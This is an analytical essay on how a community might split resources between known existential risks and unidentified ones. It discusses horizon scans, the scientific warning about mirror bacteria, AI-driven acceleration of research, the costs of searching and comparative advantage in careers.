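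The record so far doesn't settle how likely a black ball is. *A toy model for technological existential risk* treats new technologies as balls drawn from an urn, where a black ball causes human extinction. It applies Laplace's rule, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, which adds one imaginary black ball and one imaginary white ball to the record. If people have drawn 100 major technologies safely, the chance that the next one is black is 1 in 102, and the chance of at least one black ball in the next 100 draws is about 50%. But someone who thinks black balls are rare might add only a tenth of an imaginary black ball, which lowers the chance over the next 100 draws to about 7%. The two estimates use the same record but different starting assumptions. The model's creator also warns that it may be naive.

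The urn is also misleading in a way that matters for searching, because people can sometimes recognise a dangerous technology while there is still time to avoid developing it. Szilard understood what a chain reaction could do long before anyone built a bomb, and biologists have warned about mirror bacteria before anyone has made any.

### A century of inventions in ten years

If AI takes over much of scientific research, new dangers may appear much faster than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and that the technologies nobody has imagined "might be most of them".

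MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that research effort should start to grow very quickly once AI does about as much thinking in total as people do. The world's research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, but the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. They estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would take roughly a 1,000-fold increase in research effort, or 10,000-fold after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. On current trends, they expect AI research effort to grow at least ten-billion-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers.

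That leaves a margin of a million, so the argument could hold even if the growth rates were far off. It depends much more on how far thinking can replace experiments. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equations, more thinking can always make up for a fixed number of laboratories. But if scientists run out of useful things to think about until the next experiment finishes, a millionfold increase in thinking won't help much. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than drug development or high-energy physics. New weapons that need long physical testing might therefore arrive much later than new software.

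*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the narrower claim that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that this could compress years of advances in AI into months or less. Rapid progress in AI wouldn't necessarily mean equally rapid progress in chemistry or materials. METR's finding that models still did badly at tasks needing judgement is another reason for doubt.

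If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that technology will advance about ten times faster, people will have less time to deal with each danger. Three dangerous inventions that would otherwise have appeared over a century would arrive about three years apart. The twelve years between Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction and Hiroshima would shrink to about fourteen months. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that, at this pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have taken 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Even a yearly search for new dangers would have to cover about as many inventions as now appear in ten years.

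### Would work on AI be enough?

Someone who accepts this argument might conclude that the best way to deal with unknown risks is to work on AI, because AI would produce most of the new dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a strong form of this view, which holds that alignment is the only thing to work on now. If the first superintelligence is hostile, the argument goes, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it is safe, people can ask it to solve the remaining problems.

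They agree that some problems can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand makes less sense if AI will soon do it much faster. But other dangers could appear before any AI can manage them, and some preparations take years. New treaties and institutions are slow to set up, and officials need time to learn about a subject before an emergency. A group that seizes power with a less advanced AI would also control the more advanced AI that was supposed to help everyone else.

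The effect on the budget depends on what the AI work involves. Suppose two-thirds of the risk Ord assigns to unforeseen dangers comes from inventions that AI would bring about, and that work on AI reduces this part by the same proportion as it reduces the risk from AI itself. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, AI's share of the budget rises from 60% to 73%, and the share for unidentified risks falls from 20% to 7%. But alignment research alone might not reduce the risk from new inventions this much, since an AI that faithfully follows instructions could still invent a weapon for its owner. Slowing AI research, or limiting the kinds of research people let AI do, would probably reduce that risk more.

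### When does a search pay for itself?

A search is useful only if it could change what people do. Economists measure that usefulness as the value of information, which is how much people can expect a decision to improve from learning something before they make it.

Suppose a community has 100 units of money, each of which normally does one unit of good, and spends 2 of them searching for neglected dangers. If it finds nothing, it does 98 units of good instead of 100. If it finds a danger, it moves a fifth of the remaining money there, where each unit does three times as much good, for a total of 98 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 3) = 137.2. With a 10% chance of such a find, the expected total is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 137.2 = 101.9, which is more than 100, so the search is worth doing. It breaks even when the chance of success is about 5%.

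False alarms make the search less attractive. If the community moves a fifth of its money to a danger that turns out not to matter, it does only 78.4 units of good. With a 10% chance of a real find and a 10% chance of a false alarm, the expected total is 99.96, slightly worse than not searching. Searching is also less valuable if somebody else would soon have noticed the danger anyway.

| Assumptions about the search | Break-even chance of a real find |
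|---|---|
| Costs 2% of the budget, no false alarms | 5% |
| The same, but a false alarm is as likely as a real find | 10% |
| Costs 2%, no false alarms, but others would soon find the danger, so only a quarter of the gain remains | 20% |
| Costs 0.2%, no false alarms | 0.5% |

The cost of the search matters as much as anything else, and the example supports a small search more clearly than a large one. Two per cent of the $1.8 billion expected for AI safety in 2026 is $36 million, and 0.2% is $3.6 million. A $3.6 million search plausibly has a 1 in 200 chance of redirecting a fifth of the budget to something three times as useful. A 1 in 20 chance is harder to defend for a $36 million search, especially if the searchers sometimes raise false alarms.

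A much stronger case comes from an informal model that treats the problem as a game. There are 100 possible extinction events, grouped into categories, and an unlucky dice roll in any turn sets one off. The player can eliminate a known category in one turn or uncover an unknown one in two. In the most extreme case, 82 of the events are unknown and each forms its own category. Eliminating every category then takes 264 turns, of which the player spends 164, or 62%, uncovering unknown ones. The model's creator suggests that players should generally spend their early turns uncovering unknown categories.

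The 62% comes mostly from the assumption that uncovering a danger takes twice as long as eliminating it. If uncovering took one turn and eliminating took two, the player would spend only 29% of the game uncovering. Anyone who has worked on AI safety will probably find the second version more realistic, since people identified the danger from AI decades ago and are still far from eliminating it.

The game also favors eliminating all 18 known dangers before looking for others. In the extreme case, eliminating a known danger removes one event in one turn, while uncovering and then eliminating an unknown one takes three turns to remove one event. Searching first makes sense only if the unknown categories are, on average, more than about three times as large as the known ones, and nobody knows whether they are.

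The game also favours searching by assuming that every search succeeds, every find is real, and nobody else discovers a danger by accident. Letting new dangers appear during the game would make searching even more valuable, as the creator thinks, if players could find them early. But a search in 2026 may have no chance of finding a danger that depends on discoveries from the 2060s. Small, regular searches would suit such dangers better than one large early search.

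### Protection that needs no named threat

Some measures would help even if nobody recognised a danger until it arrived. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides protection into three layers, all of which must fail for a danger to cause extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone.

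General resilience is worth most against the dangers that people are least able to prevent, as an invented example shows. Suppose prevention fails 10% of the time, response 20% and resilience 5%. The chance that a potential catastrophe causes extinction is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1%, and halving the failure rate of resilience lowers it by 0.05 percentage points. If prevention always fails because nobody has recognised the danger, the chance of extinction is 1%, and the same improvement in resilience lowers it by 0.5 percentage points, ten times as much.

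Refuges are one way to improve resilience. A stocked and isolated shelter could preserve a group of people through a pandemic, a nuclear winter or something nobody has thought of. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, mention a possible precedent. Around 70,000 years ago the human population may have fallen to between 3,000 and 10,000, perhaps after a volcanic eruption, and then recovered. Researchers disagree about the size and cause of this fall. A refuge wouldn't help much against a hostile superintelligence or a permanent world dictatorship.

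Food reserves would help whenever harvests fail, whether the cause is a volcano, a nuclear war or a new crop disease. But a year's supply of grain for eight billion people would cost about $440 billion, not counting storage, if each person needs 0.6 kilograms a day and grain costs $250 a tonne. The community can't pay for that, though it could try to persuade governments to hold larger stocks or pay for research on cheaper emergency food.

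Better institutions could help against a wider range of dangers, including ones that leave everybody alive but powerless. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this especially promising because it would also help with "unknown unknown" challenges. They want governments to let officials use the best AI models securely, and to hire and pay for more technical expertise. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a signal that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, so that officials can prepare to act quickly. These ideas are cheap compared with food stores, but it is much harder to tell whether they work.

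Bostrom considers worldwide surveillance and strong global government, a more extreme form of general protection that could guard against many different black balls. He also discusses the dangers of both. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of his paper, points out that readers often misunderstand Bostrom, who says that mass surveillance would be necessary if biotechnology let a single malicious person kill billions, not that it is necessary already.

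Surveillance is a poor choice for people who don't know which danger they face, because it could also help a government stay in power permanently. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, also find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They prefer banning or delaying dangerous technologies, and they think many researchers are wrong to dismiss this as impossible. Their example is the 1976 convention against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed further research. It shows that countries can give up a technology, though this one was probably less useful to them than AI.

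### The case against dividing risk by hazard

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to listing hazards and dividing effort between them. In their view, this misses the weaknesses that make many different hazards dangerous. They want researchers to study four things together:

- Hazards are the events or processes that could cause harm, such as a pathogen or an eruption.
- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that make the harm worse, such as a power grid that fails easily.
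- Exposure is how many people or systems are in the way.
- Response risks are harms that people cause while trying to deal with the danger.

A moderate volcanic eruption, for instance, could be catastrophic if it damaged important infrastructure and other systems failed as a result. If a war destroyed the equipment for a geoengineering project that was cooling the planet, temperatures would rise very quickly, even though the project might look fairly safe on its own. Neither danger would rank high on a list of single events that could kill everybody.

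Cremer and Kemp also think the usual approach rewards speculation. Evidence limits claims about climate change, but almost nothing limits what people can imagine about a future AI. A field that looks for one hazard able to kill everyone, they write, "will end up writing science fiction". They suggest setting a minimum standard of plausibility before a risk gets much attention. This would make it hard to justify spending money on an unidentified danger, because nobody can show that a danger they can't describe is plausible. Their argument therefore supports repairing known weaknesses over searching for new threats.

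Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept part of this criticism. They warn that too strong a focus on certain risks can lead people to overlook others, and cite research suggesting that past mass extinctions happened after ecosystems had already become fragile. But they think researchers can study sudden disasters, slow collapses and more theoretical dangers side by side, and that progress on one need not come at the expense of the others. This is a fair description of a research field, where ideas from one topic often help with another, but it is less true of a budget, because money spent on a power grid can't also fund alignment research.

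A funder can include work on weaknesses shared by several risks when dividing its money. If a more reliable power grid lowered the combined risk by more per dollar than alignment research does, the grid should get the money. Many measures against shared weaknesses will fail this test, because governments and companies already spend huge sums on electricity, healthcare and food. Working out how to restart essential services after a collapse may pass it, if hardly anybody pays for that now.

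Some of the best measures also depend on knowing the hazard. A DNA company needs to know which orders could be part of a weapon, and improving the power grid is no substitute for testing AI models for deception. Cremer and Kemp don't want people to stop studying hazards, so their criticism is mainly a reason to add another kind of work. Their criticism would affect the split most for someone who expects collapse to come from several moderate disasters at once.

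### Can anyone find unknown risks, and is it safe to look?

Unknown risks may be too hard to work on. Cremer and Kemp doubt that researchers can reliably predict, years or decades ahead, which future technologies will be the most dangerous. Beard and colleagues add that extinction risk tends to arise where social, environmental and economic systems interact, and these interactions are hard to model.

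This is a serious problem for predicting the dangers of 2080, but a search can instead look for dangers that existing science already makes possible and that few people have noticed. Somebody who visited physicists in late 1933 and took Szilard seriously would have learned about the chain reaction years before governments did. The warning about mirror bacteria also came from scientists who understood the field, which suggests that searchers should spend much of their time talking to specialists. It is still unclear how often this works, because people remember successful warnings more easily than searches that found nothing.

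Searching for unidentified risks can also do harm. An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause damage, and a list of overlooked ways to destroy civilisation would contain many. Szilard faced this problem when he asked other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions. To persuade most of them, he had to explain why, which meant telling more people about the danger. Bostrom thinks secrecy would eventually have failed even with government support, because other scientists would have made the same discovery and some of them would have talked.

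The chance of a leak should therefore count against a search. In the earlier example, a real find was worth about 39 units. Suppose one in four finds leaks, and each leak does as much harm as a find that doesn't leak does good. The average value of a find then falls by half, and the search needs about a 10% chance of success to break even instead of 5%. If leaks were much more harmful, the search could make things worse however often it found something.

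The danger of a leak depends mostly on how easily someone could use the information. Making mirror bacteria would take skilled scientists years of work, so a public warning probably helped governments and other scientists more than it helped attackers. Publishing a way to build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery would be more dangerous, because many more people could use it. People who search for new dangers should decide before they start who will see their findings, and they should be most careful about weapons that need neither rare materials nor much skill.

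## How is horizon scanning done, and what has it found?

In a typical horizon scan, a few dozen specialists suggest developments that may matter later, score one another's suggestions in private, meet to debate the highest-scoring ones, and then score them again. Researchers published two such scans of bioengineering, in 2017 and 2020. Neither final list includes mirror bacteria, although some scientists were already trying to work out how to make them.

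### From a long list to twenty issues

The organisers first choose the participants, which matters because a scan can only produce what those people know or can find out. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) had 27 participants, all from Britain or the United States. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) had 38 from six continents, half of them new.

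Each participant suggests two to five issues, which should be neither too broad nor too narrow. For example, the organisers in 2017 considered the whole topic of research that could help or harm people too broad and a single symposium about it too narrow, but changes in the rules for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous about right. After merging duplicates, the organisers had 70 candidates in 2017 and 83 in 2020.

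Everyone then privately scores each candidate out of 1,000 for how plausible, new and important it is. Some people score more generously than others, so the organisers subtract the person's average from each score and divide the result by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely their scores vary. If someone's scores average 500 with a standard deviation of 200, a score of 800 becomes (800 − 500)/200 = 1.5. The organisers then average each candidate's adjusted scores, and about half of the candidates go on to a workshop.

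Before the workshop, at least two people look into each shortlisted issue. In 2020 the group discussed each one for about ten minutes, and the person who had proposed it could not speak until three others had. Participants then scored the issues again, still in private. The organisers published 20 of the issues, unranked and grouped by how soon they might matter.

| | Wintle and colleagues, 2017 | Kemp and colleagues, 2020 |
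|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 38 |
| Candidate issues, without duplicates | 70 | 83 |
| Issues shortlisted for the workshop | 34 | 41 |
| Issues published | 20 | 20 |

Eleven of the final 20 issues in 2020, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 before the workshop and the second round of scoring. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion changed people's minds. It probably did, but the second scores also came from a smaller group, because 13 of the 38 participants couldn't attend.

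Participants agree less than a single list of 20 suggests. In 2017 the median correlation between two people's first-round rankings was 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Averaging the rankings makes them more reliable. Wintle and colleagues compared 210 pairs, which implies 21 people, and a second panel of the same size and kind should produce an average ranking that correlates at roughly 0.7 with the first. The average is therefore some guide to what such people think, but the difference between 20th and 25th place could easily be luck.

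### What the participants flagged

The 2017 list includes gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, as well as the editing of human embryos, yeast that makes opiates, and attacks on computers using malicious DNA sequences. In 2020 participants flagged automated "cloud" laboratories that run experiments without checking their purpose, and drugs that a government could use to make people more obedient. Both lists contain many beneficial developments, such as better crops, and very little that could threaten humanity's survival.

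On average, 69% of the specialists who took part in the 2020 scan had already heard of each issue on the final list. These scans are therefore more useful for informing ministers and funders about what specialists are discussing than for finding something that nobody has noticed.

In 2020, the organisers tried to correct for this by secretly asking two participants to act as devil's advocates and suggest more speculative issues. They proposed nine, of which six reached the shortlist and four reached the final 20. That is 44%, compared with 24% of all candidates. Nine issues are too few to prove much, but the change took almost no effort.

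The selection rules are a bigger problem for anyone interested in existential risk. In 2017 participants set aside extreme risks from small malicious groups as too well known, and xenobiology, the creation of organisms with an unfamiliar chemistry, as too improbable, difficult or far off. Wintle and colleagues admit that improbable and distant issues can be worth scanning for, and suggest a separate process for them. The existential risk community would need that process, since the dangers it worries about are mostly improbable or distant.

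Later scans have often been broader. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026) drew on 192 scientists and looked 12 months and five years ahead. Its main messages are that AI is becoming part of basic infrastructure and that rules are lagging behind technology. Both are reasonable, but a funder couldn't use either to decide which new danger to investigate.

### How scientists turned against mirror life

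Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution works in small steps, so it couldn't reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, but people might be able to build such a cell.

In 1992 a team reported the first mirror-image protein, and chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out that a mirror organism would be immune to attack by ordinary life. Hardly anyone followed this up. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a workshop in February 2019 where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists discussed ideas for America's National Science Foundation to fund and chose mirror bacteria as a strong candidate. John Glass, a participant who builds synthetic cells,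 recalls that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists attended. The foundation then awarded a $3 million grant to design and build mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

Open Philanthropy had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and somebody in its biosecurity group suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to work on this and other dangers. Esvelt grew more worried as he read. In February 2022 he described the problem to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman over dinner, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted.

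A larger group, including Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, then tried to disprove the danger. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, wasn't worried at first, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that the cells that first detect an invader use receptors that depend on handedness. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report.

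### The argument and its critics

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) first ask whether a mirror bacterium could feed itself outside a laboratory. Some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on those alone. Engineers could also give a mirror bacterium the genes to digest ordinary sugar.

Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut up, a step that helps the immune system recognise an invader, and that they don't reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked inside people, animals and plants. Outside a host, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it.

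Adamala and colleagues don't think people could undo a release of mirror bacteria. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some places, but nobody could spread them through every ecosystem. Engineers could make the first mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but somebody else could fairly easily remove that safeguard. Adamala and colleagues can't rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, and recommend that nobody create mirror organisms without strong evidence that they are safe.

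The evidence is good for single molecules but much weaker for whole organisms, because nobody has a mirror bacterium to test. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist who works on synthetic organisms, argued in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete too poorly with ordinary ones to survive well. Other critics point out that some carbohydrates already occur in both mirror-image forms, even in pathogens, and that the immune system recognises both. This weakens the claim that the immune system wouldn't detect a mirror organism, but it doesn't show that the body could clear the infection in time.

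Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that a broad halt to early research would be premature. The sharpest disagreement is about mirror ribosomes, which would make mirror proteins. Adamala wants research to stop short of building them, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to build them because they might produce drugs more efficiently, and he believes they would still be far from a living cell.

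Adamala and colleagues expected the ability to create mirror life to be at least a decade away. Most experts say one to three decades, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, although the geneticist George Church thinks a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work. The chemist Jack Szostak explains in *The story of mirror life* (2025) that creating it requires combining two lines of research, making mirror molecules and building whole cells from chemicals. The second has moved quickly. In July 2026, Adamala's laboratory announced simple synthetic cells that feed, grow and reproduce (Zimmer and Hernandez, 2026). They aren't mirror cells, and the 2024 warning explicitly supported most research of this kind, but such progress makes a mirror cell easier to imagine.

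### What funders and governments have done

Most of the people who might have built mirror bacteria seem to have stopped trying. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the scientists who warned about these bacteria don't believe anyone is actively pursuing them now. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders have said they won't pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells.

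Other bodies have mostly studied the problem. The US National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that some of the scientists founded, and published the proceedings in 2026. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board advised countries to put international guardrails in place well before mirror life becomes possible. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work with China in particular, because an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

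Work on defences is at an early stage. Nield reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that researchers at Strathclyde and Durham have proposed, but not tested, a way to detect mirror organisms by adding fluorescent probes to a sample and measuring how the light twists. So far, the warning has changed what some funders pay for and what governments discuss, but the moratorium UNESCO recommends isn't binding on laboratories.

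### Did a scan find it, or did specialists?

Neither bioengineering scan put mirror life on its final list. In 2017 participants flagged microbes with an altered genetic code, which would be harder for viruses to attack and might "grow unchecked in natural ecosystems". The argument about mirror bacteria includes the same ecological concern, but the participants set aside xenobiology, a field that usually includes mirror life. Two people who thought about catastrophes, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Millett, helped write up both scans, but the rules of the exercise favoured nearer and likelier developments.

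Specialists made the argument convincing, but the push came from a funder's staff, whose job was to look for biological catastrophes, and from a researcher with time to read outside his field. Many of the specialists had known about mirror molecules for years, and some had accepted funding to build mirror cells. Chemists didn't know how far biologists had got with synthetic cells, biologists didn't know how large a mirror molecule chemists could now make, and neither group had asked immunologists.

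The basic warning had also been in print since 1992, but nobody had the job of taking it seriously, asking the right people about it and keeping at it for several years. This suggests that funders should spend less on listing many possible dangers and more on investigating a few of them properly. A formal scan could still supply some of the candidates, if somebody keeps the ones that participants reject as too unlikely.

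This is a single success, and we don't know how many of Open Philanthropy's other investigations found nothing useful. The same organisation, under its new name, also helps pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, so it has supported the search, the early research and part of the response. That isn't a reason to dismiss the warning, because several of the scientists who signed it gave up a long-term goal of their own by doing so. But a funder in this position should also pay capable sceptics to look for flaws in the case.

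### How often are scans right?

Conservation biologists have the best-known track record. Their first annual global scan, in 2009, identified 15 issues. Ten years later, five had become major global issues and six more had grown in importance, according to *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*. Kemp and colleagues add that conservation scans identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before the public noticed them. They also cite a review which found that a long-term forecasting exercise in health was accurate on 14 of 18 issues.

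These figures probably make scanning look better than it is. An issue counts as having grown in importance even if it grew only slightly, and broad issues are more likely to grow than narrow ones. The 73% also has no baseline. If 60% of the issues that participants rejected had grown too, the scoring would have added little. Somebody could check this, because Kemp and colleagues published the anonymous score sheets for their long list, including the rejected issues.

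Missed issues are harder to count because nobody has a complete list of what came to matter in bioengineering after 2017, and people would disagree about what belongs on it. Some misses aren't visible yet. For example, whether leaving out mirror life was a mistake depends on how dangerous it is, which ideally will never be tested by experiment.

Participants can identify an important issue but misjudge when it will become relevant. In 2017, they placed technologies for responding quickly to new pandemics among the issues that would be most relevant more than ten years later. Within three years, companies were testing Covid-19 vaccines developed with such technologies.

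For existential risks, a high success rate would be a bad sign. Suppose a scan lists 20 dangers, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next ten years if nobody acts. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so a review after ten years would most likely find 20 false alarms, even though the list was well worth having. It makes more sense to judge such a scan by whether other experts still think each danger deserves attention after seriously trying to disprove it.

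### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma for early warning. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Mirror life is unusually easy to give up now, because no company sells a product that needs mirror bacteria and chemists can make most of the useful molecules in other ways. Giving it up would be much harder in the scenario Glass imagines, where a drug company already has a factory full of mirror bacteria and promises that they can't escape. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* also argues for acting before the technology exists instead of imposing safeguards afterwards.

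False alarms can do harm too. If Zhu is right about mirror ribosomes, banning them would delay useful medicines without making anyone safer. A warning can also draw attention to something dangerous, which may be why Parker, Crawford and colleagues at RAND wrote a separate guide, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (2026).

One way to reduce both harms is to choose restrictions that people can lift later. In 1975 geneticists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had safety rules. The US government issued rules the next year and relaxed many of them as scientists gained experience. The early caution delayed some research but didn't stop the field. Mistakes from too little caution are harder to reverse, since nobody could recall a mirror bacterium that had spread through the soil.

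Adamala and colleagues apply this idea by recommending limits on particular steps, such as making a complete mirror genome, while leaving most research on mirror molecules alone. They also want regular reviews as the science changes. This is probably the most practical answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because people don't have to predict exactly when a danger will arrive if they agree in advance at which step to stop and check.

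### What governments look for

National risk registers mostly cover known dangers. Britain's register describes emergencies such as a pandemic or a failure of the power grid, and estimates how likely each is over the next few years and how much harm a plausible worst case would do. This helps officials plan hospitals and fuel supplies. But the format cannot include unidentified risks, and a danger twenty years away would fall outside the period it covers.

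The United States went further with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The law covers threats from emerging technologies in general, as well as pandemics, nuclear war and natural hazards. It also requires a comprehensive list of threats, including very unlikely ones, so it is broad enough to allow a search for threats that haven't yet been identified.

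In the RAND assessment that followed in 2024, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues covered only six hazards, all already well known: asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. The law calls for a new report only every ten years, whereas the investigation of mirror life took about five years from Esvelt's first grant to the warning in *Science*. A new danger could therefore appear and become hard to control between reports.

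Governments respond better once somebody has given them a specific problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, for instance, explains to American legislators how oversight might work, while noting that the technology isn't feasible yet. Officials can probably rely on others to find some dangers, but they need somebody to call who can judge whether an outside warning is serious, and a budget they can use even if the danger isn't in the register yet.

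### What a small team would cost

A standing team would cost about $2.4 million a year, which is very little compared with what funders spend on AI safety and less than the grant that the National Science Foundation awarded for building mirror cells. This assumes four full-time staff, at $250,000 each with overheads, and one scan a year. If 38 participants each spent five days on the scan at $1,000 a day, their time would cost $190,000, and travel for 25 of them might add $50,000. The total also includes three outside investigations a year, at $400,000 each, which would let people like Esvelt follow up the most worrying ideas.

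The scan itself takes only a tenth of this budget, and the investigations take half. This split is based on the history of mirror life, where coming up with the idea took little effort but checking it took years. Four people couldn't cover every science, so they would have to spend much of their time connecting specialists who don't normally talk to one another.

At $2.4 million, the team would cost about 0.13% of the $1.8 billion expected for AI safety in 2026. Even if a find moved only 1% of that money to work three times as useful, one such find every 15 years would justify the team's cost. One find like mirror life in 15 years might be enough, if the warning is right and people act on it.

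## How should the split depend on who is choosing, and when?

A split such as 60% for AI and 20% each for engineered pandemics and unidentified technologies describes everyone's combined effort, so individual virologists and funders don't need to divide their own time or money that way. The best split also changes over time, because some work does more good early and some dangers may arrive before many people are ready for them.

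### Why one person should usually specialise

Suppose a virologist would do 4 units of good a year working on pandemics and 5 on AI, while a machine-learning engineer would do 1 and 10. If AI safety has plenty of room for more people, both should work on it. But if the second person to join does only half as much good there, a virologist who joins after the engineer would add 2.5 units on AI, compared with 4 on pandemics. Together they achieve 14 units by working in different fields and 12.5 by both working on AI. The virologist has a comparative advantage in pandemics, meaning they do the most good there once we account for other people's choices.

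Someone can have a comparative advantage in work that a colleague would do better. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives the example of Carlie, who would do 2 units of good in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave, who would do 1 and 4. If there is one job of each kind, Dave should take the research job, because together they would then do 8 units of good rather than 6, even though Carlie is the better researcher and Dave would do more good in outreach.

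Choosing by comparative advantage works only if people respond to one another. If Dave takes the outreach job whatever happens, Carlie should do research. Comparative advantage may also matter less in a large field, where adding one person hardly changes the value of adding another. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests starting with the job in which you would do the most good on your own, and adjusting if you learn something about the other candidates. Employers can help by telling you how much better you would be than the next candidate, and what that person would do instead.

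In *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2025), Ajeya Cotra applied this reasoning to generalists, such as people who are good at operations or writing. She bet that some of them should move from AI to biosecurity, although she put existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. Since AI has roughly ten times as many specialists as biosecurity, by those figures the next person would be about equally useful in either field. Her case therefore depends largely on her other claim, that biosecurity has more straightforward work that nobody is doing yet.

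Specialists lose more by changing fields. If the virologist needs three years to retrain and there is room for both people in AI, switching does more good only if the virologist has more than 15 working years left. Over 20 years, the virologist would do 85 units of good by switching and 80 by staying. Over ten years, the figures would be 35 and 40. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* makes the same general point, that a major change of field makes more sense early in a career.

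The time it takes to learn a field is also the main reason not to divide one career between hazards. If each field takes three years to learn, someone with ten years has seven productive years left after learning one field but only four after learning two. A community of hundreds doesn't have this problem, because different people can learn different fields. Some people work on both AI and biology, for instance by testing whether models help users make pathogens, but that work is also a speciality.

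### When one grant displaces another

A grant sometimes adds to a different kind of work from the one it is labelled as funding. Suppose a funder pays for a stock of masks that does 10 units of good, but a second funder would otherwise have bought them. The second funder instead spends the money on testing AI models, which does 7 units of good. The first grant has therefore added 7 units of good through AI testing, even though it is recorded as pandemic spending.

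80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* describes two opposite mistakes that follow from ignoring how other donors would respond. A donor who fills a $100,000 funding gap at a research institute might claim full credit, although others would probably have filled it in time. Or the donor might conclude that giving is pointless because others will pay, although filling the gap frees the others' money and saves the institute's leaders time on fundraising. The value of filling the gap depends on how good the other donors' next choice is.

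Funders who all aim at the same ideal total can also overshoot it. If pandemic work is $30 million short and three funders each give $30 million without telling the others, the field ends up with $60 million too much. The next year, all three may hold back. They could avoid this by sharing their plans early and agreeing on who pays for which part of the gap.

Disagreement can lead funders to choose extreme splits that none of them thinks ideal. Suppose two funders have $100 million each. One wants the combined money split $120 million to AI and $80 million to pandemics, and the other wants the reverse. The first will give everything to AI and the second everything to pandemics, because each is trying to correct for the other. The total comes out even, which is a reasonable compromise, but neither budget reflects its funder's view of the ideal split. If one funder then closes down, the other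 has no staff in the area that funder supported.

### Dividing money between worldviews

Coefficient Giving divides its money by worldview as well as by estimated impact. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016), who led the organisation at the time under its earlier name, defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These beliefs can concern facts, morals or how to reason under uncertainty.

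Someone who wants to maximise expected value compares every option on one scale, weighting outcomes by their probability, and funds the best. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* rejects the idea that such a scale clearly exists. The organisation uses four worldviews, which focus on global health, global catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animals, and generally funds each according to how credible it seems. It accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard.

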